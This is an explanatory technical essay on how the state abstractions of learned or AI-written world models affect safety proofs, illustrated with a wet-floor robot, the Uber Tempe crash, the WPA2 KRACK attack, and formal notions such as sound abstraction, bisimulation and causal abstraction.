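# Inspecting the State Abstractions of Learned and AI-Built World Models

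## What a world model's state space is and why a safety proof depends on it

A world model describes how an environment responds to actions. Given the present situation and a possible action, it predicts what follows, usually as probabilities. It can be a set of equations, a computer program or a trained neural network. Engineers use world models to plan, to train other systems in simulation and, in one line of AI safety research, to prove that an AI system will stay within acceptable limits. Such a proof is mathematical reasoning about the model, and it applies to the real environment only if the model includes the right things. If the model was learned in training or written by an AI, possibly no person decided what it should include.

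A world model's state space is the set of situations it can distinguish. A weather model, for example, may represent the temperature and pressure in every ten-kilometre square but not the colour of roofs. Every model has to leave some details out. The state abstraction is the map from detailed states to coarser ones, which determines which variables the model keeps and which situations it treats as the same. Granularity is how finely the model divides what it keeps (ten kilometres or one, degrees or just "hot" and "cold"). Causal structure is which variables the model lets change which others, including through the agent's own actions.

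### A robot on a wet floor

Suppose a delivery robot has to stop at a line. It overshoots with probability 0.001 on a dry floor and 0.2 on a wet floor, and the floor is wet on 5% of days. Its owner requires the chance of overshooting to stay below 0.02 per run.

A detailed model has a variable for the floor with two values, wet and dry. A coarser model merges the two into a single state, "floor", with a single overshoot probability. If the robot makes the same number of runs every day, that probability is the average:

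0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.00095 + 0.01 = 0.01095

The calculated risk of 0.01095 is below the limit of 0.02, so the robot passes. The arithmetic is correct, but 0.01095 is an average over dry and wet days, and the risk on any given day is different. On dry days it is a tenth of that or less. On wet days the robot overshoots one run in five, which is ten times the limit. Wet days are only 5% of days but account for about 91% of the overshoots.

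Whether that is a failure depends on what the owner meant. If the limit applies to the average over a year, the merged model gives the right answer. If it applies to every day, the merged model is useless. It has no state that represents a wet floor, so nobody can even write the requirement down in it.

Suppose the robot can also mop, which makes the floor wet. In the detailed model, mopping moves the world from dry to wet and multiplies the overshoot risk by 200. In the merged model, mopping moves the world from "floor" to "floor", so it has no effect, and the model cannot represent the hazard the robot creates. The yearly average is also wrong, because the 5% figure described a floor the robot did not mop. If mopping leaves the floor wet for a quarter of all runs, the true rate is 0.75 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05075, while the merged model still gives 0.01095. The robot exceeds its limit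 once more than about 9.5% of runs happen on a wet floor.

A person inspecting a model has to find out which variables it has, which situations it treats as the same, and what it represents as causing what. A model can be right about one of these and wrong about another. It may have a variable for the floor but treat a damp floor and a dry one as the same. Or it may track wetness perfectly but attribute it to the weather, with no link from the mop to the floor. Calling a model "inspectable" therefore means little without specifying which of these things a person can learn by inspecting it.

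Good forecasts tend to help least with the causal question. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives a driving example. A model can learn that poor visibility is correlated with collisions, but a safety engineer needs to know how worse visibility or degraded sensors would change the risk. Zou, a research fellow at the University of York, thinks current world models predict well but mostly leave out operating assumptions, causal dependencies and safety constraints. This is an engineer's judgement in a short essay, unsupported by measurements, but the mopping robot shows how it could be true of a model that made excellent forecasts before someone attached the mop.

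### Hand-written, trained and AI-written models

People write some world models by hand. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) mentions models for aircraft controllers, epidemic simulators and particle physics simulators. Whoever wrote the model chose each variable, so a reader can see the state space, though it may be the wrong one.

Other models come from training. A neural network receives recordings of observations and actions, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters until its forecasts match what happened next. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the safety of such models, set out the general form. At time t the agent has a history h_t, consisting of everything it has observed and done so far. An encoder e with trained parameters θ compresses that history into an internal state:

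z_t = e_θ(h_t)

The model then gives a probability distribution over what comes next, given that state and an action a_t:

p_θ(z_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t, c_t, d_t | z_t, a_t)

Here o is the observation, r the reward, c a safety cost and d an event such as the end of the task. Real systems may leave some of these out. The internal state z_t, called the latent state, is a list of unlabeled numbers.

In this kind of model, the encoder is the state abstraction. If it maps two histories to the same z_t, the model has merged them, even if they differ in the world. Training determines which histories are merged, and Wang and colleagues point out that the physical content of a latent state may not be directly visible. They also observe that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable that determines which action is safe. For example, if the robot's reward counts deliveries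 and ignores overshoots, training on reward doesn't specifically push the encoder to preserve information about how wet the floor is.

How much information a trained model keeps about what it observes depends on its design. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learns to predict only rewards, the value of positions and good moves, and never reconstructs what it observed. Rewards, tasks and search targets largely determine what such a model preserves. Models that generate video produce output people can look at, but a convincing video can still show incorrect physics or cause and effect.

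The newest source is a language model that writes the world model as a program, often called a code world model. Dalrymple and colleagues like this approach because it scales and because the program may be readable by default, since language models learned to program from code people wrote. The variables have names, so a person can search the file for one called floor_wet and learn whether it is there, which hours of studying a latent state might not reveal. But the search helps only someone who already suspects that a wet floor matters, and a program for a real factory could have thousands of variables.

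### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper whose authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes a scheme for giving AI systems safety guarantees. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded a programme built on the same idea. The scheme has three parts. The world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification formally states, in the world model's variables, which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that, relative to the world model, proves the system meets the specification or bounds the chance that it does not.

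Dalrymple and colleagues want this because testing can miss serious faults, even when red-teamers attack a system to find them. The world model is necessary because, without one, a verifier can only establish relations between a system's inputs and its outputs. It could prove that a chatbot never prints a certain string, but nothing about what happens to a person who follows the chatbot's advice.

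They place two demands on the model that bear on its state space. It must describe the world finely enough to express the specification, and it should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, if feasible by allowing for more than can really happen. The first demand is much weaker. Expressing "The robot overshoots on fewer than 2% of runs" requires a variable for the robot's position but nothing about the floor, so the merged model can express that sentence even though it lacks the one variable that decides whether the sentence is true. The second demand rules out the merged model, because the model omits a relevant effect of mopping. But the verifier can't detect the omission, since it checks the specification only against the model.

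Merging states is also tempting. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract state space can make some specifications easier to express and verification more tractable, though its predictions may be less accurate. A model with n yes-or-no variables has up to 2ⁿ states, so dropping ten variables cuts that maximum by a factor of 1,024. The person running the verifier notices this benefit immediately, but may not notice the loss of accuracy as long as the floor is wet on only 5% of days.

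People can delegate almost all the work on the proof itself. A few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a formal proof, so people need to understand only that small checker, not the proof or the AI system. This is a real strength of the scheme, but the checker confirms only that the conclusion follows from the world model, not that the model is accurate. A proof from the merged robot model would pass.

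### Levels 0 to 5

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world modelling by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Some levels involve a probabilistic causal model, which specifies which variables influence which others and with what probabilities. Level 4 relies on the notion of a sound abstraction, a coarser model whose possible behaviours include all those of the detailed model. The right-hand column below applies the ranking to inspection.

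| Level | World model | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world lie buried in the training data and the implementation | The AI system's behaviour |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box | Its forecasts against real outcomes |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models | Whether it gives enough weight to particular models that people have made, such as published scientific ones |
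| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-made, after a full audit by human experts | Every variable, every value and every causal link |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | What the proof establishes and from which premises. A machine checks that the merging is safe |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world | The specification |

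The ranking is not a scale of readability. Levels 0 and 5 both do without a world model, for opposite reasons.

In the wet-floor example, a tester with a Level 1 simulator can compare forecasts for wet and dry days and may notice that they are identical, but only if the tester thinks to try wet days. At Level 2, an engineer can write down a small model in which wetness matters and see how much credence the generator gives it. This test is sharper, but it still covers only suspicions that somebody already has. At Level 3, an auditor can read the whole list of variables but must notice that wetness is missing, which takes a different skill from spotting an error in something present. Finding the omission stops depending on people only at Level 4. The figure of 0.01095 could not hold there, because the real robot does far worse than that on some days.

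The paper acknowledges a gap even at Level 4. Whether a molecule is poisonous to humans depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Those facts have to come from data, so the question of which ones the model includes arises again. A single system may also mix levels, with rigorous models of its sensors and much looser ones of social life.

Dalrymple and colleagues put hand-written models at Level 4 or 5. They put models written by language models at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. Models that an algorithm infers from data go at Level 2, or at Level 4 if they pass additional checks. The rating for hand-written models looks generous, since an engineer could easily write the merged robot model by mistake. For models written by language models, the difference between Level 2 and Level 3 depends on human reading, and the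 scheme assumes that this reading works.

Critics can object that the world is too complicated for any accurate model of it. One of the paper's replies is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that provably meets the specification for n steps in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.001, that is about 0.905 over a hundred steps and about 0.37 over a thousand. But somebody has to supply ε, and a person who does not know that a variable is missing has no basis for estimating how much its absence adds to ε.

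Another reply is that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate modelling is possible. The most interesting reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit. This is right for a model that people can read, but if the model is a trained network whose encoder nobody can interpret, it is hard to see what has become explicit, because the assumptions have moved from the AI system's parameters into the world model's parameters.

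People are the hardest part of the environment to model, and the paper offers a way to keep the model readable by giving up some precision. The model can list actions a person might take instead of predicting which one they will take. The verifier must then show that the system is safe for every action on the list, so the safety proof depends on which actions the list includes.

### Tempe and KRACK

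On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software sorted each object it detected into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the typical goal of that class and the object's earlier positions. Two rules mattered in this crash: the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its class changed, and it assigned no goal to pedestrians who were not near a crossing.

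The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four and a half seconds, it switched her class between "vehicle" and "other" several times, then changed it to "bicycle", "other" and "bicycle" again. Each change erased her tracking history. The software predicted that she would stay still or travel along the neighbouring lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, and then, by design, it suppressed braking for one more second.

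The sensors had detected her the whole time. The state abstraction treated an object that had been moving across the road for several seconds as the same state as one that had just appeared at the same spot. The set of goals was also incomplete. The investigators wrote that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Both rules were still in place after Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times.

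The software could predict a path across the road for someone it consistently classed as a pedestrian, so the problem lay in how its rules combined. The NTSB identified the car's human operator, who was looking at a phone, as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment among the contributing factors. No one had offered a formal proof about the car. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* records that Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version, which classed the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This was Uber's own simulation, and the new version contained other changes, so the result cannot isolate the effect of keeping the history. It does suggest that the sensor data had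 been good enough.

The other case, the Wi-Fi security protocol WPA2, had a proof. When a laptop joins a WPA2 network, it and the router exchange four messages, called the "four-way handshake", to confirm that both hold the right secret and to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005 researchers published proof sketches for the core of the handshake and judged it secure. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2 without guessing the password, using a key reinstallation attack (KRACK).

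The laptop installs the key when the third message arrives and starts a counter at zero. Each packet it encrypts uses the next counter value, which must never repeat with the same key. The laptop confirms with the fourth message, which the attacker blocks. Without that confirmation, the router treats the third message as lost and sends it again. The laptop then reinstalls the same key and resets the counter to zero, so the next packets reuse earlier values, which lets the attacker decrypt traffic.

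The earlier proof had established that the key stays secret and that both parties in the handshake are who they claim to be. Both properties hold throughout the attack. But the proof did not model key installation, so it treated a laptop that had installed its key once and one that had installed it twice as the same state. Vanhoef noticed the difference while rereading one implementation's code, when he wondered what would happen if the function that installs the key ran twice.

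Putting the missing variable back took substantial research. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, built the first formal model of WPA2 detailed enough to show the KRACK attacks. It treats deriving a key and installing it as separate events and keeps track of the counters. They also had to let the attacker exploit repeated counter values. Formal models of protocols had traditionally assumed perfect cryptography, meaning that nobody can decrypt a message without the key, and under that assumption a repeated value does no harm. The model exhibits the attacks when the countermeasures are left out, and Cremers and colleagues proved that the keys stay secret when certain countermeasures are included. Until then, engineers had only informal arguments that the patches worked, and in 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens had found ways around both their own first proposal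 and the version that the IEEE, the body behind the Wi-Fi standard, had adopted.

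## Theory: when a simpler state space still gives right answers

The WPA2 proof and the merged robot model both went wrong because they treated two different situations as one. But every usable model does that somewhere, usually without harm. Mathematicians and computer scientists have several tests for telling harmless merges from harmful ones. Three of them matter for safety proofs, and a model can pass one and fail the others. Sound abstraction keeps the worst cases, bisimulation keeps exact probabilities, and causal abstraction keeps the effects of interventions.

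All three tests compare a coarse model with a more detailed model, not with the world. The delivery robot example includes a detailed model, but there may not be one for a trained network or a program that a language model wrote. In that case, an auditor cannot run the tests but can still use them as a list of questions.

### Sound abstraction

Dalrymple and colleagues define a sound abstraction in a footnote. The detailed model has a set of states X and a rule f that gives the probabilities of the next state. The coarse model has its own states A and its own rule g. A relation, a, links each detailed state to the coarse states that can stand for it. The coarse model is sound if

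f∘a ⪯ a∘g

The compositions in the formula are read from left to right. f∘a means "take a step in the detailed model, then translate the result into coarse terms", and a∘g means "translate first, then take a step in the coarse model". The sign ⪯ means that the right-hand side contains the left, so the coarse model must allow everything the detailed model can do.

The merged robot model fails because its single overshoot probability, 0.01095, matches neither the dry floor's 0.001 nor the wet floor's 0.2. Letting g return the range [0.001, 0.2], which contains both values, fixes this.

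Researchers have long used ranges of this kind in work on Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard mathematical form for models with actions. An MDP consists of states, actions, a reward R and a rule T for the probability of each next state. According to David Abel's thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Robert Givan and colleagues worked with "bounded" MDPs, each of which represents a family of possible models, and gave an algorithm that converges on correct bounds for the family.

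Soundness preserves upper bounds on harm because containment that holds for one step holds for any number of steps, so every path through the detailed model has a counterpart in the coarse one. A limit that holds on every coarse path therefore holds on every detailed path. For the robot, the worst case in the range is 0.2, which is above the limit of 0.02, so the verifier does not certify it. That is the right answer for an owner who wants the limit to hold every day. A better robot that overshot on only 1.5% of wet runs would have the range [0.001, 0.015] and would pass, without the coarse model needing a variable for wetness.

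The range also survives the mop, since it already covers a floor that is always wet.

The range is conservative. Suppose the owner meant the limit as a yearly average. The robot complies, at 0.01095, but the range cannot show this because it omits the fact that only 5% of days are wet. At ten runs a day for a year, the range allows an expected total of about 4 to 730 overshoots, while the true expectation is about 40. The upper figure assumes the floor is wet every day, which only the coarse model permits. A failed check on a sound abstraction can therefore be a false alarm, and some verification tools respond by automatically splitting the state that caused it.

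A model that allows any probability from 0 to 1 is sound for every robot but useless. An auditor therefore has to check both that each range covers the extremes of the states inside it and that the ranges are narrow enough for the model to certify something. Data from typical days is not enough to check coverage, because the ranges must also cover rare states.

### Bisimulation

Bisimulation is stricter. Two states may share a group only if they give the same reward and have the same chance of moving to every group, whatever the agent does. For merged states s₁ and s₂, every action a and every group G:

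R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a)

Σ_{s′∈G} T(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ_{s′∈G} T(s′ | s₂, a)

For Markov chains, which have no actions, mathematicians call the corresponding condition lumpability. If it holds, the coarse model gives exact probabilities for any sequence of groups, however long. It preserves upper bounds, lower bounds and averages, as long as the specification mentions only the groups and the agent chooses its actions by group.

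In 1997 Dean and Givan gave an algorithm for finding such groupings. It starts from any division of the states into blocks and finds the coarsest way of splitting them further so that, for each action, all the states in a block have the same probability of going to each block. The result depends on the starting division. If that division puts every state in one block, the condition already holds, because every state moves to that block with certainty, so the algorithm returns a model that doesn't distinguish any states.

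Someone therefore has to specify first which outcomes must be kept distinct. If the robot's designers separate "overshot" from "stopped in time", the algorithm must also separate wet floors from dry ones, because the probability of overshooting differs between them. If the designers supply only a reward that counts deliveries, and overshooting never delays a delivery, then wet and dry floors can share a state, and so can overshooting and stopping. That grouping is a valid bisimulation for deliveries. An auditor told that a model is a bisimulation should ask which outcomes it had to keep distinct.

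With overshoots in the specification, wet and dry fail the test: 0.2 is not 0.001. One consequence is that the merged model goes wrong over longer periods even though its figure for a single run is exactly the yearly average. Suppose the robot makes ten runs in a day and the floor stays wet or dry throughout. The chance of at least one overshoot is:

| Case | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Merged model, any day | 1 − 0.98905¹⁰ | 10.4% |
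| Dry day | 1 − 0.999¹⁰ | 1.0% |
| Wet day | 1 − 0.8¹⁰ | 89.3% |
| Average over days | 0.95 × 1.0% + 0.05 × 89.3% | 5.4% |

The merged model gives the wrong risk for every kind of day. Its estimate is nearly double the true average but less than an eighth of the risk on a wet day. It gets the expected number of overshoots right, at about 0.11 a day. But real overshoots come in clusters, about two per wet day, and the merged model spreads them evenly because it doesn't track the floor's condition from one run to the next. The model is therefore not conservative, because it overstates the share of days with an accident but understates how bad the bad days are.

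*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* gives the general recipe for building a merged model like this one, and the recipe points to a practical check. Each detailed state s in a group gets a weight w(s), the weights in a group add up to 1, and the coarse probabilities are weighted sums:

T_φ(G′ | G, a) = Σ_{s∈G} Σ_{s′∈G′} T(s′ | s, a) · w(s)

Here φ is the state abstraction, and in the robot's case the weights w are 0.95 for dry and 0.05 for wet. In a bisimulation, every state in the group contributes the same sum, so the weights make no difference. An auditor can test this by changing the weights and checking whether the answer changes. The robot's answer changed in the mop example, so the merge is not a bisimulation.

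Exact equality is rare in models with continuous quantities, so researchers often merge states that differ by at most a tolerance ε. The thesis notes that for several kinds of approximate abstraction, this similarity is not transitive, so two states can each be close to a third but not to each other. For example, suppose there are twenty-one grades of dampness between dry and wet, each with an overshoot probability about 0.01 above the last. Each grade is close to its neighbour, but the ends are 0.199 apart, and a procedure that keeps merging neighbours will put them all in one state. Sorting values into fixed bins avoids this problem.

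The guarantees also weaken quickly over long horizons. If merged states differ by at most ε in the value of each action under the best policy, the loss from acting on the coarse model is at most

2ε·R_max / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest reward per step and γ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward one step later. With γ at 0.99 the bound is 20,000·ε·R_max. If rewards are never negative, no policy can earn more than 100·R_max in total, so the guarantee is empty unless ε is below 0.005.

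### Abstractions that keep only good decisions

An abstraction can preserve less than a bisimulation does and still let an agent act well. In 2006 Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman sorted previously proposed abstractions into five types and proved that an abstraction of any type in the table below also belongs to every type beneath it. In the table, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the right-hand column applies this ordering to safety checking.

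| Type | Merged states must share | Keeps the best policy? | What a safety auditor can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ_model | The reward for each action and the chance of moving to each group | Yes | Outcomes that neither the reward nor the groups record |
| φ_Qπ | The expected total reward for each action, under every policy | Yes | How an average arises, for example from a rare disaster |
| φ_Q* | The expected total reward for each action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Yes | What a less than optimal agent would do to the world |
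| φ_a* | The best action and its expected total reward | Yes | The consequences of every other action |
| φ_π* | The best action | Not always | How good or bad the situation is |

φ_Qπ can lose information about risk, which is easy to miss. One state might lead to a certain reward of 8, and another to a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and a crash worth −10 with probability 0.1, which also averages 8. If nothing else distinguishes the two, an abstraction that preserves every expected reward may merge them, and the merged state then lacks the information needed to apply a limit on crashes.

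Coarser abstractions can drop whole variables. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman describe a small grid world with four variables, the coordinates X and Y, a "Color" and a "Counter". One action raises Color, with a penalty that grows as Color rises. Another raises Counter, with a fixed penalty. Neither action is ever the best choice. Preserving the value of every action (φ_Q*) requires X, Y and Color. Preserving the best action and its value (φ_a*) requires only X and Y. Preserving the best action alone (φ_π*) requires only X, but planning with X alone on a new task produces a worse policy.

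Dropping Color gives a route planner a smaller model without making its plans worse. Walsh and colleagues point out that φ_a* gives the smallest models that still guarantee optimal planning. But suppose a safety engineer later adds a rule that no single action may lose more than five points. Whether the rule can be broken depends on Color, which the model no longer includes.

This is why the weaker types are unsafe for checking a new specification. They discard information that did not affect the reward, or did not affect the best choice, but people write safety specifications largely because the reward leaves things out. Unlike a planner, a verifier also has to evaluate the policy the agent actually follows, which may not be the best one. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) treats evaluating a given policy as a separate problem with its own conditions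 for ignoring information, and notes that researchers had hardly studied abstraction for that purpose.

Some models are designed to sit low on the ladder. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) places MuZero, EfficientZero and TD-MPC2 among models that keep only the statistics needed to compute values. These models perform well partly because they don't use capacity for anything else. If one of them leaves out a safety variable, more training on the same task gives no reason to expect that variable to appear.

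### Causal abstraction

Kim restates a standard result of causal inference, that a model can forecast well and still be wrong about the effects of interventions. A grouping of states might preserve all the probabilities in the recorded data but fail when somebody intervenes. Causal abstraction covers this case.

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, give the definition that later work builds on. A structural equation model computes each variable from other variables plus random noise. An intervention, do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x. Take a detailed model with variables X and a coarse one with variables Y. A function τ translates detailed values into coarse ones, and a function ω translates detailed interventions into coarse ones. The coarse model is an "exact transformation" of the detailed one if, for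 every intervention i on an agreed list,

P^i_{τ(X)} = P_Y^{do(ω(i))}

Intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the result must give the same probabilities as making the matching intervention in the coarse model. Every coarse intervention must also have at least one detailed counterpart, so that it corresponds to something a person could do. Finally, adding interventions at the detailed level must never undo one at the coarse level.

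Rubenstein and colleagues use cholesterol to illustrate how a simpler state space can give wrong answers. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and ran trials in which diets raised or lowered it. Some trials found that higher total cholesterol raised the risk of heart disease, and others found that it lowered the risk. Total cholesterol is the sum of two types, LDL and HDL, and the current consensus is that LDL raises the risk while HDL lowers it. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the risk. This makes "raise total cholesterol" ambiguous as an intervention, and measuring the total more carefully would not have resolved the disagreement between the trials.

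The robot's coarse model fails in the same way once the robot can wet the floor with a mop. The detailed model has a variable for wetness and one for overshooting, while the coarse model has only overshooting. If the list of interventions is empty, the coarse model is exact for a single run, since both models give an overshoot probability of 0.01095. If the list includes "make the floor wet", the detailed model gives a probability of 0.2 under that intervention. The coarse model gives 0.01095 with no intervention, 1 if an overshoot is forced, and 0 if a stop is forced. None of these equals 0.2, so no choice of ω works.

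An auditor mainly needs to know which interventions were considered, because a model is causally consistent only for those. They have to include everything the AI system can do, not just what it did while the training data was being collected.

Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern proposed stricter definitions in 2019. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) reports their objection that a lucky choice of probabilities can hide an inconsistency in an exact transformation. For example, one machine might display the face of a tossed coin while another displays the opposite face. If the coin is fair, both display heads half the time, so their probabilities match even though the machines disagree on every toss. The probabilities would differ if the coin were biased.

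Their best-known stricter notion, constructive abstraction, sorts the detailed variables into clusters and makes each cluster one coarse variable. It then sorts the possible values of each cluster into bins and makes each bin one coarse value. It also requires interventions on the coarse variables to have the same effects as interventions on the matching clusters. This form is close to ideal for an inspector because the clusters show which variables the model keeps, the bins show its granularity, and the intervention requirement tests its causal structure.

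Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, write the consistency condition, for this and several related notions, as one equation:

τ∘Q_L = Q_H∘τ

Q_L is a question about the detailed model, such as the effect of an intervention, and Q_H is the matching question about the coarse one. The formula reads from right to left, as is usual for functions, and resembles the one for sound abstraction, with an equals sign in place of containment. Lorenz and Tull also define a stronger version in which each mechanism of the coarse model, not just its overall answers, must match a piece of the detailed model. That would suit an auditor who reads a program rule by rule, since under the weaker version a program can give correct overall answers even if some of its rules are wrong on their own. Lorenz and Tull report no consensus on which notion fits which situation, so calling a model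 a causal abstraction is not yet a precise claim.

When the match is imperfect, researchers measure an abstraction error, which is the distance between the coarse model's probabilities and the translated probabilities of the detailed one. For the robot, the gap in overshoot probability on a single run is zero without the mop and 0.2 − 0.01095 = 0.18905 on a freshly mopped floor. Tests that leave out the mop would therefore miss this large error.

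Passive data cannot close that gap. In *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle*, D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues (2025) learn abstractions from observations alone and warn that even zero error does not guarantee that the learned abstraction is the true one. In the linear case they study, a map and its negative both have zero error, so a coarse variable that rises with wetness would fit the data as well as one that falls with it.

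### Merges that lose information, and a counterexample

Most practical simplifications violate these conditions. In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) focus on the requirement that two detailed values may share a coarse value only if they have the same downstream effects. They write that people generally assume this requirement holds but can rarely verify it, because the true detailed model is rarely available.

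Their example has three insurance plans. A claim succeeds with probability 0.9 under plan 1, 0.1 under plan 2 and 0.9 under plan 3. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive. An analyst who records only whether the plan is cheap or expensive cannot say how likely a claim is to succeed if someone chooses a cheap plan, because the probability is 0.9 or 0.1 depending on which cheap plan they choose.

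Xia and Bareinboim make the question answerable by interpreting "choose a cheap plan" as a random draw from the cheap plans, in the proportions each company sells them. Plan 1 accounts for 80% of the more reputable company's cheap-plan sales, which gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The other company's proportions are the reverse, which gives 0.26. They prove that, under this interpretation, their method of building such coarse models gives consistent answers to all causal questions about the coarse variables.

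The method changes the causal structure, though. In the detailed model, the company affects a claim only through the plan. The coarse model needs a direct arrow from the company to the claim, because the company's name now carries information about which cheap plan the customer has. This arrow is correct for the coarse model, so if an auditor finds an arrow that makes no physical sense, the cause may be that states were merged.

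As evidence of safety, the averages have the same weakness as the robot's 0.01095. No customer has a plan that pays out 74% of the time, and the figure changes if the company changes what it sells. Such a model can support a claim about the average customer under present practice, but not a promise to each customer.

Meeting the formal definition is not enough either. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, build a small counterexample with a τ-abstraction, one of Beckers and Halpern's strict notions. The detailed model has one variable that takes the values 1 to 4 with equal probability, and an experimenter can set it to any of them. The coarse model rewrites the number as two bits, which it treats as two independent fair coins. Think of a cleaning robot with four programs, recoded as two switches:

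| Program | "Fast" switch | "Mop" switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off |
| 2 | off | on |
| 3 | on | off |
| 4 | on | on |

Selecting program 1 guarantees that the mop is off, so under one natural rule for matching actions to interventions, this action counts as "set the mop switch to off". The coarse model predicts that the other switch still has a 50% chance of being set to fast, but that switch is always off when program 1 is selected. The coarse model is therefore invalid, even though the detailed model was valid under that rule and the translation satisfied the definition.

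Selecting program 1 sets both switches, and the coarse model is right once someone describes the action that way. This narrows what the example proves. The abstraction's arithmetic is correct, but the definition does not determine which physical actions count as which coarse interventions, so people have to decide that separately. Jørgensen and colleagues show that if an experimenter accepts an action as the intended intervention only when the results match the model's prediction, then every model that fits the passive data passes, and no experiment can refute any of them. An auditor should therefore write down before a test which action will count as which intervention.

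They also give an opposite example, in which merging variables repairs a model. A detailed model has two causes, and some actions set both at once. A rule that treats such an action as setting only one of them makes the detailed model's predictions wrong. Replacing the two causes with their sum gives a valid model, although it is not a τ-abstraction. A coarser state space can therefore be more reliable than a finer one when the finer one separates variables that some available actions set together.

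Jørgensen and colleagues see a regress behind both examples. Under the theory, deciding whether an action carries out a coarse intervention requires checking the matching detailed intervention, and deciding whether the action carries out that one would require a still more detailed model. They name artificial neural networks as an exception, where the regress stops because a researcher can set a particular unit's activation directly and nobody can dispute what the intervention was. For a trained world model, this settles what counts as an intervention on its internal numbers, but not which action on a real floor those numbers represent.

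## Theory: why a model's behaviour does not reveal its variables

An inspector who has no detailed model for comparison can still give a world model actions and record its forecasts. But even a complete record would not show which variables the model contains, because very different state spaces can produce identical forecasts.

### One deck of cards, four state spaces

Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, study simulated worlds in which people could test AI agents before release. The title alludes to the philosophers' brain in a vat, which cannot tell a computer's signals from a real world. An agent chooses actions and receives outcomes, so all it can ever observe of its world is the interface, meaning the probability of every sequence of outcomes given every sequence of actions:

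p(y₀, …, y_t | a₀, …, a_t)

A transducer is a machine that produces an interface. It has a set of memory states and a probability for starting in each. At every step it takes the action a and its current state s, then draws an outcome y and a next state s′ together, with probability κ(y, s′ | a, s). Every interface has at least one transducer, since the memory can store the whole history.

The paper's example is a robot handling a deck of thirteen cards. The robot can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and its camera registers only whether the top card is red or black. Suppose that six cards are red and seven are black, and that the deck starts out shuffled. At least four transducers then produce the same interface:

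| What the state records | Number of states | Can it express "the queen of hearts is on top"? |
|---|---|---|
| The order of all thirteen cards | 6,227,020,800 | Yes |
| The order of the colours | 1,716 | No |
| What the colours seen since the last shuffle imply about the deck | 3,431 | No |
| Everything the robot has seen and done | Grows without limit | No |

Rosas and colleagues describe a simpler tracker than the one with 3,431 states. Theirs counts the red and black cards seen since the last shuffle and needs only about 13² states. Counting works for one pass through the deck. After that, the colours repeat in the same order, and a model has to store that order to forecast them.

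No experiment with the robot's two actions and its camera can distinguish these models. But if the owner's rule is that the robot must never leave the queen of hearts on top, only the model with the full card order can express it. A simplification that preserves only the agent's interface can lose such distinctions, so a model used for a safety proof may have to preserve outcomes that the agent cannot sense.

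### Smaller models that nobody can read

Merging card orders with the same colour pattern is a bisimulation, and it cuts 6.2 billion states to 1,716. Rosas and colleagues prove that a merge is a valid reduction in their framework exactly when it is a bisimulation. For this deck, 1,716 is the minimum for any ordinary transducer, because thirteen looks at the top card are enough to distinguish all the colour patterns. In other cases, merging can stop at a model that is larger than necessary, and Rosas and colleagues know of no general algorithm for finding the smallest one.

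Another approach puts two histories in the same state if they give the same probabilities for every future sequence of outcomes, whatever the agent does next. The result is the ε-transducer, which for the deck is the model with 3,431 states. It is the smallest predictive model, meaning the smallest whose state contains only information available from the past. The colour-order model is smaller but not predictive, because its state includes the colours of cards the robot has not yet seen.

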